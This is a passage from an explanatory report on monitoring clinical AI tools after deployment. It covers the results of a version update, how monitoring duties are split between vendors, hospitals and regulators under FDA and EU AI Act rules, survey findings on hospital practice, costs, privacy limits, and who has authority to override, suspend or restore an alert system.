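| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The plan required evidence that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 points. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity was −1.2 to +9.1 points, so version 2 passed. The 10-point margin was generous, because a loss that large would have meant missing about eight of the 34 patients version 1 caught.

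In the study, the two versions disagreed on about ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. That favours version 2, though ten disagreements are too few to prove that it is better. The study also reports a McNemar p-value of 1.00. Judging by the counts, this test compared how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both, so the p-value is not evidence that the versions were equally accurate.

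Forced vital capacity was missing for 29 of the 300 patients, so version 1 still read their scans after the update. A clinic that rarely measures forced vital capacity would still be using version 1 for most patients, even if its software were labelled as the new version.

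## Who monitors, at what cost, and who acts

No single organisation knows everything needed to build the ward alert's reliability profile: which version produced each output, what happened to each patient and whether other hospitals see similar results.

| Organisation | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the model works, and when and why it changed | What happened to each hospital's patients |
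| Hospital | Outcomes, treatments and changes in local practice | The model's workings and results from other sites |
| Regulator or registry | Results from many sites | Anything that sites and vendors don't report |

Suppose the alert's sensitivity falls from 60% to 50% in a month when the vendor installed an update and the hospital replaced its laboratory system. The hospital can measure the fall but can't easily tell which change caused it. The vendor knows what the update changed but has no outcome records. If a registry finds that 20 other hospitals received the same update with no fall in sensitivity, the new laboratory system is the more likely cause.

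This arrangement works only if each party passes on what it knows. Rao and colleagues report that participants at the NIST workshops complained of "information asymmetry in monitoring" and said organisations have little incentive to report incidents. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend that hospitals require vendors to highlight any version change that may affect patient safety. They also want a defined route for reporting problems to the vendor.

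American regulators get little of this information. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) notes that manufacturers submit almost 97% of the reports in the FDA's device database. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. Almost a third of reports arrive late, and most of those are more than six months late.

### The dispute over the FDA's request

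In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It received more than 100 replies, according to MedTech Dive. Hospitals and manufacturers disagreed about who should do the measuring.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) wrote that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of the tools they sell. Hospitals often can't see inside a model, which makes its flaws harder to find, and some rural hospitals have no staff for monitoring. The AHA asked the FDA to set standards for vendors, including performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring.

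Manufacturers replied that they already have such duties. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) listing existing requirements to monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products. AdvaMed, another industry group, argued that duplicate rules could harm safety and innovation, and that no single monitoring method suits every device. The MDMA added that locked models, which don't update themselves, may be less risky and need no special monitoring.

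Existing quality systems are a sensible place to put new duties, but complaints and incident reports omit errors that nobody notices. The argument about locked models is also weak, because calibration drifted in all four unaltered systems that Kopanitsa followed.

The hospitals have a good case for making vendors share the cost and explain their models. But a vendor can't calculate sensitivity without outcomes, so hospitals can't hand over all of the monitoring. The AHA also asked the FDA to exempt decision-support tools whose recommendations a clinician reviews independently. That exemption could cover some of the tools that hospitals find hardest to check themselves.

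Patients asked for different measurements. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that people experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care. A profile based only on sensitivity and positive predictive value would not measure these effects.

The FDA has since given ECRI, the patient-safety organisation, a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026, according to Health Data Management. He gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals. ECRI has also extended its existing network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun receiving reports. Like other incident data, those reports can't be used to calculate failure rates unless the new framework also collects the number of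 cases each device handled.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the work between the vendor, which it calls the provider, and the hospital, which it calls the deployer. For a high-risk system, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, including data that deployers may supply. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

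These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Manufacturers of those devices still have to follow the existing rules.

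The Act leaves much of the division of monitoring work to contracts. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends using procurement agreements to settle who monitors what. It lists technical measures such as error rates and software updates, clinical measures such as missed diagnoses and how often doctors override the system, and organisational measures such as staff training and use outside the approved purpose. A hospital whose contract doesn't settle access to scores and version numbers may later be unable to do its share of the monitoring.

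### Stanford Health Care's framework

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care already uses. Each system has a plan that names the measures, the review dates, the person responsible and the action to take if a measure changes. The plans cover three kinds of monitoring. The table's list of owners comes from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the framework.

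| Monitoring | Measures | Owners | A problem on the invented ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Uptime, errors and the effects of other IT changes | Data and operations engineers | Blood results stop reaching the model |
| Performance | Accuracy, PPV and drift | Data scientists and clinical informatics staff | Sensitivity falls from 60% to 50% |
| Impact | Use, feedback, and benefit to clinicians and patients | Business analysts and the tool's business owner | Nurses stop responding to correct alerts |

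After a review, managers can retrain, reconfigure or retire a system. OwnYourAI describes two decisions Stanford made after reviews. Stanford expanded the use of a language model that screens inpatients for hospice care after its pilot met the requirements. A model that identifies patients at risk of peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) fell short on measures of how staff acted on its results. Retraining the model would have been the wrong remedy. Stanford instead changed the workflow, and more patients had the recommended tests.

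The framework is Stanford's account of its own practice, so it isn't evidence that patients do better under it. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring may cost too much for health systems with fewer resources. They also warn that departments can disagree about what counts as success, which makes it harder to agree on an action in advance.

### Tasks without an owner

*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 clinicians, informatics specialists, computer scientists and legal experts. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, but most institutions monitored models only ad hoc. One interviewee described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice.

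The interviewees often thought monitoring was somebody else's job. A machine learning researcher doubted that researchers should monitor deployed systems, and thought hospital IT teams were too burdened by old software to do it. Others worried that the doctors who use the system may lack the time or expertise to monitor it. Staff turnover makes monitoring harder, because the person who understands a model may leave.

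Owens and colleagues also argue that some institutions benefit from not knowing about failures, since they may avoid liability for harm they never detected. The interviews are good evidence that hospitals put new tools ahead of maintenance, but weaker evidence of the motive, because a sample of 21 people, recruited partly through personal contacts, can't show why institutions in general behave this way.

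A much larger survey seems to contradict the interviews. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed replies from American hospitals, 71% of which used predictive AI in 2024. The table covers the 1,587 hospitals that did.

| Activity in 2024 | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
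| Evaluated accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Evaluated bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, and nearly one in five respondents still didn't know whether anybody checked the models after launch. The 79% figure also doesn't show whether hospitals monitor continuously or use outcome records. One informatics chief told Owens and colleagues that a major medical centre had begun with annual checks, which may count as monitoring in a survey. About half of hospitals didn't respond, although Chang and colleagues weighted the results to allow for this.

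An analysis of 2023 survey data, reported by Healthcare Dive, found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested their accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias. Chang and colleagues report higher figures for the same year, 80% and 73%, probably because they counted more kinds of evaluation. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test locally.

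Chang and colleagues also found that 74% of hospitals made more than one group accountable for evaluation, and about a quarter named four. Several groups can catch more problems than one, but each may assume that another is watching. An interviewee in the study by Owens and colleagues suggested copying the rules for American hospital laboratories. Each laboratory must validate FDA-approved tests locally and appoint a director who is answerable for them. It remains clear who is responsible even when the director delegates the work.

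### Money and staff time

Measured costs are scarce. Price cites a 2017 estimate that validating one kidney model and fitting it into a hospital's workflow cost $90,000, compared with more than $215,000 to develop it from scratch. The $90,000 doesn't include monitoring afterwards. If the ward alert cost the same, the hospital would spend $7.50 per stay across its 12,000 stays in the first year. A hospital with 1,200 stays would spend $75 per stay and still have too few events to measure sensitivity well.

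If the ward's reviewers read all 100 flagged charts and a random 90 of the others each month, at 15 minutes per chart, the work takes about 48 hours. A hospital with ten such systems would need about three full-time reviewers. It could reduce the work by using outcomes it already records or by auditing low-risk systems less often.

Somebody also has to pay for the software and the people who run it. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they struggle to hire experts and train existing staff, and that customers may not pay for monitoring as an extra feature. Price points out that American insurers rarely cover it. One proposal in Price's article is that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for the use of AI if hospitals share performance data. This would give hospitals a reason to report good results as well as failures, though small hospitals would still need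 help collecting the data.

Hospitals could also share staff. In Health Education England's *Local validation*, interviewees doubted that every NHS site could sustain its own testing and suggested using local specialists or central bodies. A shared team could maintain the software and calculate the results for ten small hospitals. Each hospital would still need someone who knows about changes on its wards and can find out what happened to a patient.

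External pressure may persuade more hospitals to pay for monitoring. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI that covers monitoring, according to HIT Consultant (2026). For hospitals that can't afford automated monitoring, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) recommends at least a fixed schedule, a list of measures and a threshold that triggers a formal review.

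### Privacy limits on outcome records

A hospital needs to identify patients to join alerts to outcomes, but it may not be allowed to send the joined records to a vendor or registry. Logs can contain personal data that organisations may not legally share without consent, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. Promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Removing names doesn't always make the records anonymous, because the time and details of an event may still identify someone.

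Sharing totals instead of records reduces the privacy risk, but small totals can still identify a patient. The oncology department has only 40 events a year, or three or four a month, so a monthly report broken down by age and sex could describe a single patient. The hospital could combine groups or report once a year, but then other sites would take longer to learn that the alert was failing in oncology. It could also keep detailed records for its own monthly tests and share only annual totals.

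Totals also don't show why the alert missed a patient. To find out, the vendor may need the inputs and the sequence of scores. The hospital can run the vendor's diagnostic software on its own computers, or share a few cases under a separate agreement.

Deletion rules can leave a site without the records it needs for this monitoring. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The ward has too few events in six months to measure sensitivity precisely. After that, it could keep only the score, version, threshold and outcome for each case. It would hold less personal data and could still calculate sensitivity, but it couldn't run the old cases through a new version.

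### What should follow an alarm

An alarm from the ward's sensitivity chart may be false, and a real drop in sensitivity can have many causes. The hospital should therefore decide in advance who investigates alarms and who can change or stop the system.

Schabacker told hospitals to settle this before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management separates the authority to override a device immediately from the authority to suspend it across a unit and the authority to bring it back. Joyce and colleagues report that Duke Health gives every AI system a clinical owner and a model owner. The ward could divide the decisions as follows.

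| Step | Action on the ward | Who needs authority |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Disregard an alert that is clearly wrong | The clinician at the bedside |
| Check the data | Confirm the inputs, version, threshold and recorded outcomes | The model owner |
| Restrict use | Stop direct pages to the emergency team, or switch off alerts in one department | The clinical owner |
| Recalibrate | Correct the probabilities or move the threshold, then test on recent cases | Both owners, with the vendor if the hospital can't make the change itself |
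| Suspend | Switch off all alerts and start the substitute procedure | A named senior clinician, with a deputy at night |
| Restore | Approve the evidence that the fault is gone | A governance group that doesn't run the system |

Whether to pause the system or check the data first depends on how much harm the system can do while staff investigate. The Digital Medicine Society's sequence is pause, recalibrate and retire, while *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* ties the response to the level of risk. Pausing first makes sense for an AI that prescribes drugs without a doctor's approval. The ward alert only prompts a nurse to look at a patient, so the hospital can usually check the data first.

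Suspending the alert can also harm patients. In the earlier example, treatment after correct alerts prevented eight deteriorations a month, so about two more patients could deteriorate during a week without alerts. If sensitivity fell to 50% and false alerts stayed at 76, the system would still raise 20 correct alerts a month. If four false alerts offset one correct alert, its net value would be 20 − 76/4 = 1 correct alert, so the hospital could reasonably keep it running during the investigation. After the new infection, with 12 correct alerts and 88 false ones, the net value would be 12 − 88/4 = −10, and the hospital should suspend it unless a quick repair is possible.

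Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute workflow for any tool a hospital might have to take offline. On the ward, nurses could return to scoring patients by hand at fixed times. The hospital should practise the switch, because staff who have relied on the alert for years may have forgotten the older method or never learned it.

Before restoring the alert, the governance group needs evidence that the repair worked. Waiting for enough new events would take months, but the hospital could replay stored cases much faster. It could then restart the chart with a limit of 2 instead of 4, accepting more false alarms for a short period to detect another fall sooner.

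The hospital should also work out why the failure harmed patients or nearly did. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a blameless review, modelled on the meetings in which doctors discuss deaths and complications. Staff from several professions would reconstruct what happened, using the model version, audit logs and source of the data. They might find that the laboratory feed failed on a Friday and the warning went only to someone who had left the hospital in June. The hospital would then need to repair the feed and make someone else responsible for the warning.
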